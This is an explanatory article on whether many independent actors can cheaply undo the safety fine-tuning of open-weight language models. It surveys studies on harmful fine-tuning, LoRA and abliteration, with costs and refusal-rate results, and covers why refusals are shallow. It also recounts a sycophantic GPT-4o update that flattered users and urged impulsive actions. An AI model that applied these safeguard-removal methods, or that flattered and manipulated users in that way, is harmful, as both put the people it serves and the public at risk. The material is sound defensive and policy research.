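# Can safety fine-tuning done by a few researchers be undone quickly by many independent actors?

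## What is safety fine-tuning, and who can change it once weights are public?

Safety fine-tuning is the stage of training in which a developer teaches an artificial intelligence (AI) model to refuse or avoid harmful requests. It is the main reason a chatbot declines to help someone build a bomb or commit fraud. When a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer controls any further training. But several companies, including Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek, also publish models for anyone to download, and anyone with a copy can train it further however they like. Research since 2023 suggests that such training can easily remove the refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to powerful models, sums up that research by calling such safety behaviour "shallow and cheaply reversible when weights are available".

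### How developers make a chat model

A language model is a network of simple calculating units, and its weights are the learned numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two models it published in August 2025 has about 117 billion weights, in a file of 60.8 GiB. A file that size fits on an ordinary laptop. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights in stages.

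Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer trains the network on an enormous body of text, from which it learns grammar, facts and many skills. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI used trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and 2.1 million chip-hours, equivalent to one chip running for about 240 years. The result is a "base model", which contains a great deal of knowledge but has had little training in how to answer a user.

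That instruction comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a much smaller set of examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. The company first trains the base model on ideal responses written by people or other models. It then has the model write its own responses, rates them, and adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. The ratings consider safety as well as correctness and helpfulness, which is how the model learns to refuse.

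Fine-tuning is faster and cheaper than pretraining because it uses smaller datasets, as *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) explains. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lowers the cost further by training a small add-on to the weights instead of all of them. These savings let a small safety team change a very large model, and once the weights are public, they also let outsiders reverse that change.

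Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning improves a model by letting it use knowledge it already has, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may therefore still hold the chemistry in its weights. To prevent a model from learning about a dangerous subject, developers have to use data filtering, which means removing texts on that subject before pretraining. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biosecurity material before pretraining and taught the model to refuse afterwards.

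### Closed and open release

ChatGPT users don't have access to the model's weights. They send text to a company's server and get text back, and the company can run other software in between. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from a system, which includes the model, the chat interface and, often, a filter that detects and blocks harmful requests or answers.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The holder can run it on their own machine, observe its internal activity as it works, train it further, edit the numbers directly, and pass copies on. The hardware need not be exotic. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, and its smaller sibling on systems with as little as 16 GB. (Training takes more memory than running, though LoRA narrows the gap.)

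Outside filters are the easiest protection to remove. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues call it trivial for a user with access to the model to disable it, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says so in almost the same words. The filter is still useful to a business that wants it, but it doesn't stop a person who chooses to turn it off. OpenAI acknowledged this problem when it called its document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card", explaining that other people would build the systems and would in some cases have to add their own safeguards.

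Developers also lose the ability to monitor how a model is used when they publish its weights. The company behind a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its acceptable use rules. No one has that oversight of an open model, and even researchers who only want to know how far a model has spread, or what people do with it, often cannot find out.

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases that illustrate when a developer can repair or withdraw a faulty model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, which it served through ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began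 to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users did not have to install anything and could not have kept the faulty version.

OpenAI could not have done anything comparable with gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues found was getting over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The company could publish a corrected version, or take down its own page so that fewer people find the model, but existing copies would keep working. OpenAI acknowledged this before release, when it wrote that determined attackers could fine-tune the model to bypass refusals and that the company would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. The GPT-4o fault came from OpenAI's own training, not from an attack on a safeguard, so the comparison is good evidence about who controls the copies but not about how easily refusals can be removed.

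Users can sometimes get harmful answers from closed models too, with cleverly written prompts known as jailbreaks. Some companies also sell a fine-tuning service, in which customers supply examples and the company does the training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who used such a service to remove a closed model's protections, so *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) slightly overstates the case when it treats modification of the weights as a threat only to open-weight models. But the altered closed model stays on the company's computers, and the company can screen the examples before training and delete the model afterwards. With public weights, removing the protections is far cheaper, and no one can recall the altered model.

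The same freedom also has uses. Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek's R1 model enabled independent safety research on a system close to the most advanced of its time, and they count decentralising power among the benefits of open weights.

### How safety training is lost, and how to measure the loss

Researchers use "tampering" to mean any change to a model's weights or internal activity that weakens its safeguards, intentionally or not. In harmful fine-tuning, someone trains the model on examples of complying with harmful requests. Fine-tuning on harmless data, such as a firm's specialised documents, can also weaken refusals by accident. A direct edit of the weights, which practitioners call abliteration, suppresses refusals without further training.

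Comparing a model's refusal rate, the share of harmful requests it declines, before and after the damage is a misleading way to detect it. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published jailbreak that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4. The model often answered, but mostly with vacuous or incoherent text. Such answers lower the refusal rate without being of any use to a criminal.

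Their alternative, the StrongREJECT score, runs from 0 to 1. A second language model reads each answer, records whether it is a refusal (1 for yes, 0 for no), and rates how specific and how convincing it is. The ratings run from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. Then:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

StrongREJECT gives a refusal a score of 0, whatever else it contains. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625, the average of the rescaled ratings, 0.75 and 0.5. To test these scores, Souly and colleagues had five people rate responses to harmful requests and compared 1,361 of their judgments with those of automatic graders. On the 0-to-1 scale, a simple search for refusal phrases overrated the responses by 0.48 on average, compared with 0.01 for StrongREJECT.

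Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that publishing the answers would do no harm. A high score therefore shows that a model is willing to answer and can do so coherently, but it cannot establish marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do without it.

A high harmfulness score also doesn't show that the model has kept its abilities. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the version of each attack that most weakened refusals. With no other constraint, the search produced a version of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from China's Alibaba, that scored as harmful but whose accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, had fallen from 59% to 18%. Such a model would have lost most of its usefulness to an attacker. The researchers therefore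 count tampering as successful only if safeguards weaken while general ability largely survives, and in their main comparison they allowed accuracy to fall by no more than a tenth of its original value. MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for general ability, because when accuracy on it fell by a tenth or more, scores for coding, mathematics, conversation and instruction-following each also fell by at least a tenth in 79–89% of cases.

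Even under the stricter rule, each of the 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested was vulnerable to at least one attack that pushed its StrongREJECT score above 0.74 and left its ability largely intact. These final scores need to be compared with the starting scores, however. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90, among the worst results in the set, but it started at 0.64, so tampering added only 0.26. Tamper resistance, which defenders hope to build in, is also defined with usefulness in mind, as the amount of effort needed to remove a safeguard while keeping the model useful.

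### The claim in four parts

The claim that many independent actors can quickly undo safety fine-tuning combines at least four claims: that removal is cheap, that it is quick, that many people can do it, and that it cannot be reversed. Each needs its own evidence because any one could be false even if the others are true.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* repeats a figure of under $200 for undoing safety fine-tuning in a model with 70 billion weights. That figure covers only computing. The full cost would also include training examples, skilled labour and failed attempts.

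"Quickly" is similarly ambiguous, because the time needed depends on who does the work. An expert with a working method may need very little time for a training run, while a newcomer may need much longer to find a method that works and leaves the model's abilities intact.

Hardware and skill limit how many people can remove a model's safeguards, and motive further limits how many will. Three million monthly downloads can come from fewer than three million people, since one user may download a model many times, and most users presumably want a model for ordinary work. Not everyone who could remove the safeguards needs to, because anyone who succeeds can share the altered copy.

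Tampering is irreversible only in the sense that the developer cannot make people undo it. A person with a tampered copy could still fine-tune it to refuse again. Unlike the other three claims, this one rests less on experiments than on the fact that files can be copied. A dependable way to reach copies that other people already hold would refute it, but Casper and colleagues know of none.

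## How much does it cost to undo safety fine-tuning?

According to published figures, the computing needed to undo safety fine-tuning costs from under a dollar for a small model to about $1,200 for one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026. Developers spend far more to add the safeguards.

### What Meta put into Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023), the paper that introduced Meta's Llama 2 models, describes that work in detail. To teach the models to chat, annotators wrote 27,540 example prompts with answers. They then wrote new prompts and chose the better of two answers from the models. Meta collected 1,418,091 of these comparisons and used them to train five successive versions.

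Only part of this effort went on safety. In one experiment, Meta varied the amount of safety data in the later stage of training from none to the full set of about 100,000 samples, compared with about 900,000 for helpfulness. These counts give a sense of the labour, though not the cost in dollars. If each safety sample took one minute, 100,000 would take about 1,700 hours, or ten months of full-time work for one person. The true figure is probably several times higher, because annotators had to invent the prompts and conversations in Meta's data averaged nearly four turns.

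Meta also had more than 350 people attack the models to find weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming. They included employees, contractors and specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. The testing ran in rounds over several months, and Meta trained the models on what the testers found. At first, a tester could find 1.8 prompts an hour that drew a prohibited answer from the 7-billion-weight model. After several rounds, the rate fell to 0.45 an hour.

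Developers also have to stop a model from refusing too much. Meta wrote 210 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. The more safety data Meta used, the more of these prompts the model refused. Someone who removes the safeguards can ignore this problem, though they still have to keep the model useful.

So it is only partly true that "a few researchers" do safety fine-tuning. One company, Meta, decided how Llama 2 should behave, and its staff and contractors are few compared with the people who can download the model. But hundreds of them worked on its safety, and the work was slow and expensive. If the fine-tuning is cheap to remove, that isn't because Meta put little effort into it. Developers now have other models write and rate some of the examples, so the labour per model may have fallen since 2023.

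### Three removals in October 2023

Within four months of Llama 2's release, three research teams had reported undoing safety fine-tuning. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported the lowest cost in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They paid less than $0.20 to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, on 10 harmful examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They gave the model 330 requests that broke Meta's or OpenAI's usage rules and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers rated most harmful rose from 1.8% before fine-tuning to 88.8% after.

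The smallest Llama 2 chat model held up somewhat better. Its share of top-rated harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with 10 examples and to 80.3% with 50. Using 100 examples made no further difference. This share excludes answers rated 4, so the model did not necessarily refuse the other requests.

The $0.20 price is not a reliable estimate of the cost for open-weight models, because OpenAI supplied the hardware and the training software. OpenAI could also change the terms of its fine-tuning service. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples into a set of 100 harmful ones, the share of answers given the highest harmfulness rating fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can add such examples to every customer's data, but anyone who trains a model from public weights can leave them out.

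A business can partly undo safety fine-tuning by accident, at no extra cost, when it pays to fine-tune a model for its own purposes. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on a widely used collection of ordinary instructions with no harmful content. The share of answers given the top harmfulness rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for the Llama model.

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured the harmfulness and general abilities of eight open-weight models, each with 7 or 13 billion weights, from five organisations. They fine-tuned each model on 100 harmful examples, which took no more than an hour of one chip's time, then tested it on 200 new harmful requests from categories absent from the training examples. The models had answered between 0% and 25.5% of such requests before the fine-tuning, and answered between 98% and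 99.5% afterwards.

The models' abilities barely changed. Across six tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and language, no model's average fell by more than one point, and four of the eight averages rose. Some individual scores changed more, with Baichuan 2-7B falling from 74.1 to 67.8 on common-sense reasoning. The loss of refusals also carried over to other languages. After training in English only, the 13-billion-weight Llama model answered 98.5% of harmful requests in Chinese and 92.5% in French.

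On that same Llama model, Yang and colleagues raised the share of harmful requests answered from 0% to 93% with 50 examples and to 99.5% with 100. Meta had used about a thousand times as many safety samples. The comparison with the red-teamers is just as lopsided, though looser because the tests differed. Months of attack and repair had raised the time needed to find one working prompt to a little over two hours, and an hour of computing then made nearly every prompt work.

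Yang and colleagues had a machine with eight data-centre chips, but left larger models for later because of hardware limits. The same month, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) showed that, with LoRA and a compressed copy of the weights, one chip was enough for the 70-billion-weight model, then Meta's most capable open-weight model. Lermen and colleagues also undid the safety training of the two smaller Llama 2 chat models and a model from the French company Mistral, on a budget of less than $200.

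The original 70-billion-weight model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), while the altered one refused 5 (0.6%). A person read the altered model's answers to confirm the count. On a second set of 520 requests, the altered model refused 5, or about 1%. Its score on a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge was 63%, compared with 62% for the original. Lermen and colleagues withheld the altered weights, the training examples and the exact method so that others could not easily repeat the work.

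*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes this $200 as spending on computing. The money also paid for generating the training examples, but not for the three researchers' time.

A simple jailbreak prompt, which is free, also cut the refusal rates of the original Llama 2 chat models, but only to between 35% and 55%. The $200 fine-tuning produced a model that almost never refused. That difference may not matter much to someone with a single question, but it could matter a great deal to someone who wants a model to carry out a long series of harmful tasks.

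### Cheaper methods and larger models

The cost of removal fell quickly over the next year. Meta's next generation of models, Llama 3, came in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety fine-tuning from the smaller version in five minutes on one chip, for less than $0.50, and from the larger in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. It could also be removed from the smaller version in half an hour on a free cloud service. Newer methods cut the five minutes to one and the 45 minutes to 30. According to *Badllama 3*, removal had taken hundreds of chip-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023.

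The published price of undoing safety fine-tuning in a 70-billion-weight model fell from under $200 to under $2.50 in nine months. This overstates the improvement, because the earlier figure covered training examples and work on several models, while the later one covered only a single training run. But computing time did fall, because of better methods rather than weaker safeguards in one particular model.

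Four researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested whether it is harder to remove safeguards from very large models. For *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, they used ten models from Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. They removed the safeguards in two ways, by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples and by editing the weights directly (abliteration).

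They wanted to know how much dangerous help a model could give before and after. Because publishing real weapons questions with correct answers would be dangerous in itself, they used two substitutes. To measure willingness, they wrote requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks and counted how many the model answered. To measure knowledge, they used nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on related science and computing. They then multiplied the two:

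effective dangerous capability = share of requests answered × share of questions correct

The "safety gap" is the difference between this score with the safeguards and without them. On biology, most of the original Llama-3 models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, so they scored below 0.05, though the 70-billion-weight version answered many more. After the safeguards were removed, models answered as many as 95%, and their knowledge hardly changed.

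The gap widened with model size because larger models answer more questions correctly. The 1-billion-weight Llama model got about 55% of the biology questions right and the 405-billion-weight model about 85%. If removing the safety fine-tuning made each model answer 95% of requests, the small one would score 0.52 and the large one 0.81. The Qwen models showed the same pattern. So the widening gap is evidence that larger models are more dangerous once stripped, not that they are easier to strip.

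It does show, however, that size gave little protection. The same 51 examples worked on models whose sizes differed by a factor of several hundred. Fine-tuning usually made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, but larger models lost less. Abliteration caused no material loss at any size where the researchers could apply it.

The largest model, with 405 billion weights, was harder to work with. The FAR.AI software worked on models of up to about 300 billion weights on a machine with eight high-end chips. For the largest model, the researchers had to write separate code and use a compressed copy, and they could not get abliteration to work on that copy. A skilled team could deal with these difficulties, but a beginner relying on ready-made software could not have.

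The exact scores are only a rough guide. Random guessing would get about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, which makes the small models look more capable than they are. A model that answers harmless questions correctly may still answer dangerous ones badly. The sample was also small, with only two model families, both of which had ordinary safety fine-tuning and no special defence against tampering. Hossain and colleagues later found that all 21 of their models were vulnerable, which suggests that at least the ease of removal is not limited to Llama and Qwen.

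### Prices in 2026

By 2026, anyone could download models with about a trillion weights, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In April 2026, researchers from Brown University, the Californian research centre Constellation and several other institutions published a safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5. They removed its safeguards with about ten hours of one tester's work and, according to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, less than $500 of computing. Refusals fell from 100% to 5%, and the model kept its core abilities. Some of the evaluators belonged to a fellowship run by Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot, but other teams had found similar results on smaller models.

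The highest figure comes from a September 2026 report by Anthropic researchers on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from China's Zhipu AI that can build working cyberattacks. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about the report, puts the cost of removing the model's safeguards at about $1,200. The unaltered model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models do, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. After abliteration it refused 6% of them, and a lighter version refused 14%.

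Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in showing that open ones are unsafe, so an independent replication would be useful. Its figures also suggest that removing the safeguards may not have been worth the money. Tom's Hardware describes two ways to bypass them without changing the weights, which worked 64% and 92% of the time. If those rates are comparable with the refusal rate, spending $1,200 on removal was only slightly more effective than the better bypass.

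*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) applied abliteration to 24 models from ten developers, ranging in size from 0.6 billion to a trillion weights. The whole project took about 600 chip-hours on a machine with eight chips, or roughly three days if all eight ran together. That is an average of 25 chip-hours per model, though the largest models presumably took most of the time. If a chip rents for $4 an hour, the computing would cost $2,400 in total, or $100 per model. OpenAI used about 3,500 times as many chip-hours as the whole project to pretrain gpt-oss-120b alone.

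| Year | Source | Model | Weights | Cost or time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | Undisclosed | Under $0.20 | Top-rated harmful answers rose from 1.8% to 88.8% |
| 2023 | Yang and colleagues | Eight open-weight models | 7 and 13 billion | Up to 1 chip-hour each | Harmful requests answered rose from 0–25.5% to 98–99.5% |
| 2023 | Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat | 70 billion | Under $200 | Refusals fell from 95% to 0.6% |
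| 2024 | *Badllama 3* | Llama 3 | 8 billion | 5 minutes, under $0.50 | Safety fine-tuning removed |
| 2024 | *Badllama 3* | Llama 3 | 70 billion | 45 minutes, under $2.50 | Safety fine-tuning removed |
| 2025 | *The Safety Gap Toolkit* | Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 to 405 billion | 51 examples, one eight-chip machine | Dangerous requests answered rose from under 5%, for most models, to as much as 95% |
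| 2026 | Nexairi Mentis | Kimi K2.5 | About 1 trillion | Under $500, about 10 hours | Refusals fell from 100% to 5% |
| 2026 | Vonk; Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 | – | About $1,200 | Refusals fell to 6% |

Larger models cost more to alter. In the 2024 figures, a model with about nine times as many weights took nine times as long. But better methods have offset much of the growth in size. Between Llama 2 in 2023 and Kimi K2.5 in 2026, the number of weights rose about fourteenfold, while the reported upper limit on the cost rose from $200 to $500. Even the $1,200 for GLM-5.3 is about the price of a good laptop. These comparisons are rough, since the teams used different methods and counted different things, and "under $500" could mean much less than $500. They are still enough to show that removal has not become expensive for ordinary people as models have grown.

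The number of training examples needed hasn't grown with model size either. Teams in the early studies used between 10 and 100 examples, and 51 were enough for models far larger than any in those studies. Someone can write or generate that many in a day.

### What the prices leave out

None of the dollar figures includes wages. For Kimi K2.5, ten hours of skilled work at an assumed $100 an hour would cost $1,000, twice the computing budget. The ten hours also exclude the years the person doing the work had spent learning how to test and alter models.

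The *Badllama 3* prices also leave out failed attempts. They cover one run with a method that works, but a team that starts without a method has to pay for the trials needed to find one. Checking the altered model adds to the cost, because it takes more computing, and sometimes an expert reader, to confirm that the model gives sound answers and hasn't lost its abilities.

For the largest models, the biggest cost missing from these estimates is the hardware to run them afterwards. Tom's Hardware notes that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed would take an enormous amount of computing power. The eight-chip machine in *Not All Refusals Are Equal* had 1.1 terabytes of memory, about what a trillion weights need at one byte each. At the same assumed $4 per chip-hour, renting it for a day would cost about $770, more than the cost of removing Kimi K2.5's safeguards.

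Anyone who runs such a model on rented machines pays that bill, whether or not they have altered the model. But most people who use the original version pay a company that runs it and spreads the cost of the hardware over many customers. Someone with an altered copy has to rent the machines alone, share them with others, or find a company willing to host it. A smaller model avoids the problem because it can run on a single chip or a good home computer, but it stores less knowledge.

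## Why does so little training undo it?

Meta used about 100,000 safety samples to train Llama 2, and 100 harmful examples were enough to cancel their effect. Researchers have offered four explanations. Safety training may change little beyond the opening words of an answer. Refusal may depend on a small part of the network. A fine-tuned model may tend to return to what it learned from the much larger body of pretraining text. The dangerous knowledge may still be in the model, so an attacker only has to restore access to it. All four could be true, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

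### The opening words of an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so the first few words of an answer strongly influence the rest. Text that begins "I cannot fulfill" rarely goes on to give instructions. A model learns this pattern in pretraining, before any safety training.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that safety training uses this pattern as a shortcut. They think the training mostly teaches a model to open with a refusal and does little to make harmful content unlikely later in an answer. Xiangyu Qi also led the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

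The researchers first tried the shortcut on base models, which have had no safety training. Starting a model's answer with the five words "I apologize, but I cannot" and letting it continue achieved most of the effect of safety training. The share of 330 harmful requests that got harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the smallest Llama 2 base model, and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Google's Gemma 7B.

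To see whether developers' own safety training works this way, the researchers compared each safety-trained model with its base model. They gave both a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer, then compared the probabilities that the two models assigned to the next token. The divergence at position k in the answer is:

D(k) = Σ p_safe(w) × log [p_safe(w) / p_base(w)]

The sum runs over every token w that could come next, and p_safe and p_base are the probabilities that the safety-trained model and the base model give that token. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions. Suppose a response can open only with a refusal or with compliance. If the safety-trained model gives these openings probabilities of 96% and 4%, and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 2.05. If the models split 52–48 and 50–50 between two possible words later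 in the response, the divergence there is less than 0.001.

In both Llama 2 and Gemma, the safety-trained model diverged from the base model far more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on. After those first tokens, it continued the answer much as the base model would have. The small Llama 2 chat model went on to produce harmful text 42.1% of the time when it was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when it was given the first 40.

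The usual training methods give a model little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. When the model later learns from ratings of its own answers, it already opens with a refusal, so it rarely produces the harmful openings that would earn a bad rating. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) makes this argument mathematically, with a theorem implying that standard training concentrates its changes on the early tokens and leaves intact the base model's ability to continue an answer that has already begun.

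Harmful fine-tuning then reverses the change to those tokens. A safety-trained model gives a compliant opening a very low probability, so a training example that starts with one produces a large error there, and training makes its largest corrections where the error is largest. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the small Llama 2 chat model on harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

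They also tried to make safety training deeper. They fine-tuned the same model on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal, along with ordinary requests to keep the model useful. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the new version produced harmful text 2.8% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the original. This training helped much less against fine-tuning. After training on 100 harmful examples, the new version gave harmful answers to 55.2% of requests, compared with 88.9% for the original.

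Their other fix limits how far fine-tuning can change the model's predictions for the first five tokens. With this limit, the same 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers only to 4.6%. With a weak limit applied equally to every token, the share reached 86.2%. This is good evidence that the opening tokens matter. But the fix works only if the person doing the training uses it, so it offers no protection once the weights are public.

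Safety training changes more than the opening words of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe text at each position in an answer, which is related to the divergence but not the same. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0, nearly three times as much, with a method that trains in stages. So even the standard method had some effect well into the answer.

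A model may also detect harm internally while still writing a harmful answer. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal activity separates harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answers grow longer. The difference is clearest when researchers insert the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. This suggests that safety training leaves usable signals deep in an answer, even when they do not stop the harmful text.

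### A small part of the network

Refusal also seems to depend on a small part of the network. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched two Llama 2 chat models for weights that matter for refusing but not for ordinary tasks. These made up about 3% of the total. With those weights removed, the smaller model failed to refuse more than 90% of harmful requests, up from zero.

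The researchers found a similar result when they treated each large table of weights as a sum of simpler patterns, known as ranks. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, severely weakened refusals. This may help explain why LoRA, which can change only a limited number of ranks, works so well for removing safeguards.

But refusal and general ability also share some weights. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for safety, including those that also served ordinary tasks, the smaller model's average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% to about 35%. The 3% is therefore only the part of the safety mechanism that they could separate from general ability.

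Two details make the result less striking. Accuracy stayed above 50% after the more careful removal, but it started at 58%, so the model could have lost up to 14% of its original accuracy. The rule in *TamperBench*, which used a different test, allows a loss of only 10%. Wei and colleagues also counted any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, a method that Souly and colleagues found to exaggerate harm.

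Refusal seems to depend on more than these weights, because holding them fixed during fine-tuning often fails to preserve it. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the smaller model on harmless instructions. After training on 50 examples with no weights held fixed, the model failed to refuse 91% of harmful requests. Holding two-thirds of all its weights fixed reduced that only to 85%. Holding weights fixed made a large difference only with ten examples, where it cut the failures from 53% to 23%.

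The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. A small safety-critical region can therefore explain why direct edits undo safety training, but it is not enough to explain why fine-tuning does.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found an even simpler structure in a model's internal activity. As a model processes each token, it produces a list of thousands of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a particular pattern across the numbers, and it may correspond to a concept, such as a language or a mood.

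The researchers studied 13 chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. In each, they found one direction that affected refusal. Suppressing it made the model answer harmful requests, and strengthening it made the model refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The second test shows that the direction can cause a refusal and doesn't merely accompany one. Abliteration uses this finding to stop a model from refusing.

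The effect varied between models. With each developer's default instructions, the altered Qwen 72B gave harmful answers to 78.0% of test requests, compared with 4.4% for the altered Llama 2 70B. Without the instructions, the Llama figure rose to 62.9%. Something besides the single direction evidently contributed to Llama's refusals, but whoever runs an open-weight model chooses its instructions. Arditi and colleagues caution that the direction might represent danger or harm instead of refusal.

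Later research found more than one direction that influences refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models and found cone-shaped regions, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction influences refusal. Larger Qwen models appeared to support cones with more dimensions.

Some of the directions worked independently, meaning that suppressing one did not change how strongly another appeared in the model's activity. In a small Gemma model, suppressing more of them weakened refusal further, which suggests that they are separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues could not rule out that other parts of the network also contribute.

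Different reasons for refusing also seem to have different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the directions for 11 categories of refusal on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Typical scores were between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet strengthening or weakening any of the directions had much the same effect on behaviour. In each case, more refusals of harmful requests came with more refusals of harmless ones.

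"A single direction" is therefore too simple a description of refusal, but refusal still seems to involve few dimensions. Five dimensions are a tiny fraction of the 1,536 to 5,120 in the internal activity of the Qwen 2.5 models that Wollschläger and colleagues compared. Even if refusal has several mechanisms, they may be few enough for an attacker to suppress together.

### The pull of pretraining

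Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to their original behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity. They argue that this happens because pretraining uses vastly more data than safety training, so any further training disturbs the effects of safety training much more than those of pretraining.

They derive this from the link between prediction and compression. A model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits, so the amount by which it compresses a dataset is a measure of how well it fits that dataset. Their theorem covers three datasets: a large one for pretraining (D₁), a smaller one for safety training (D₂) and a much smaller one for later fine-tuning (D₃). Let k be the size of D₁ divided by that of D₂, and l the size of D₃ divided by that of D₂. Then, when k is very large and l is very small:

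dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ measure the model's fit to the pretraining data and the safety data, and dγ/dl is the rate at which each changes as the new dataset grows. Θ means "in proportion to, up to a constant factor", so the fit to the safety data changes about k times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data, up to that factor.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 10 million documents and then fine-tunes it on 10,000 safety examples, so k is 1,000. Someone else then fine-tunes it on 100 new examples, so l is 0.01. If the new examples shift the fit to the pretraining data by 0.001 and the constant is 1, they shift the fit to the safety data by 1. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on a stiff spring and a soft spring joined end to end, where the same force stretches the soft one much further.

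The constant could make this difference much smaller. The theorem assumes that the probabilities of different texts in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few values are large and most are small. The constant depends on α, the number that sets the shape of this distribution, and the proof assumes that α is large. In the proof, the fit to the safety data changes about k/α² times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. If α were 10, the thousandfold difference in the example would shrink to a tenfold one.

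Other assumptions limit what the theorem can establish. Ji and colleagues treat the datasets as independent and the model as a compressor that can capture text only to a limited depth. More importantly, their model compresses all three datasets together, while real developers train on them in sequence. The calculation therefore leaves out any advantage the most recent training might have.

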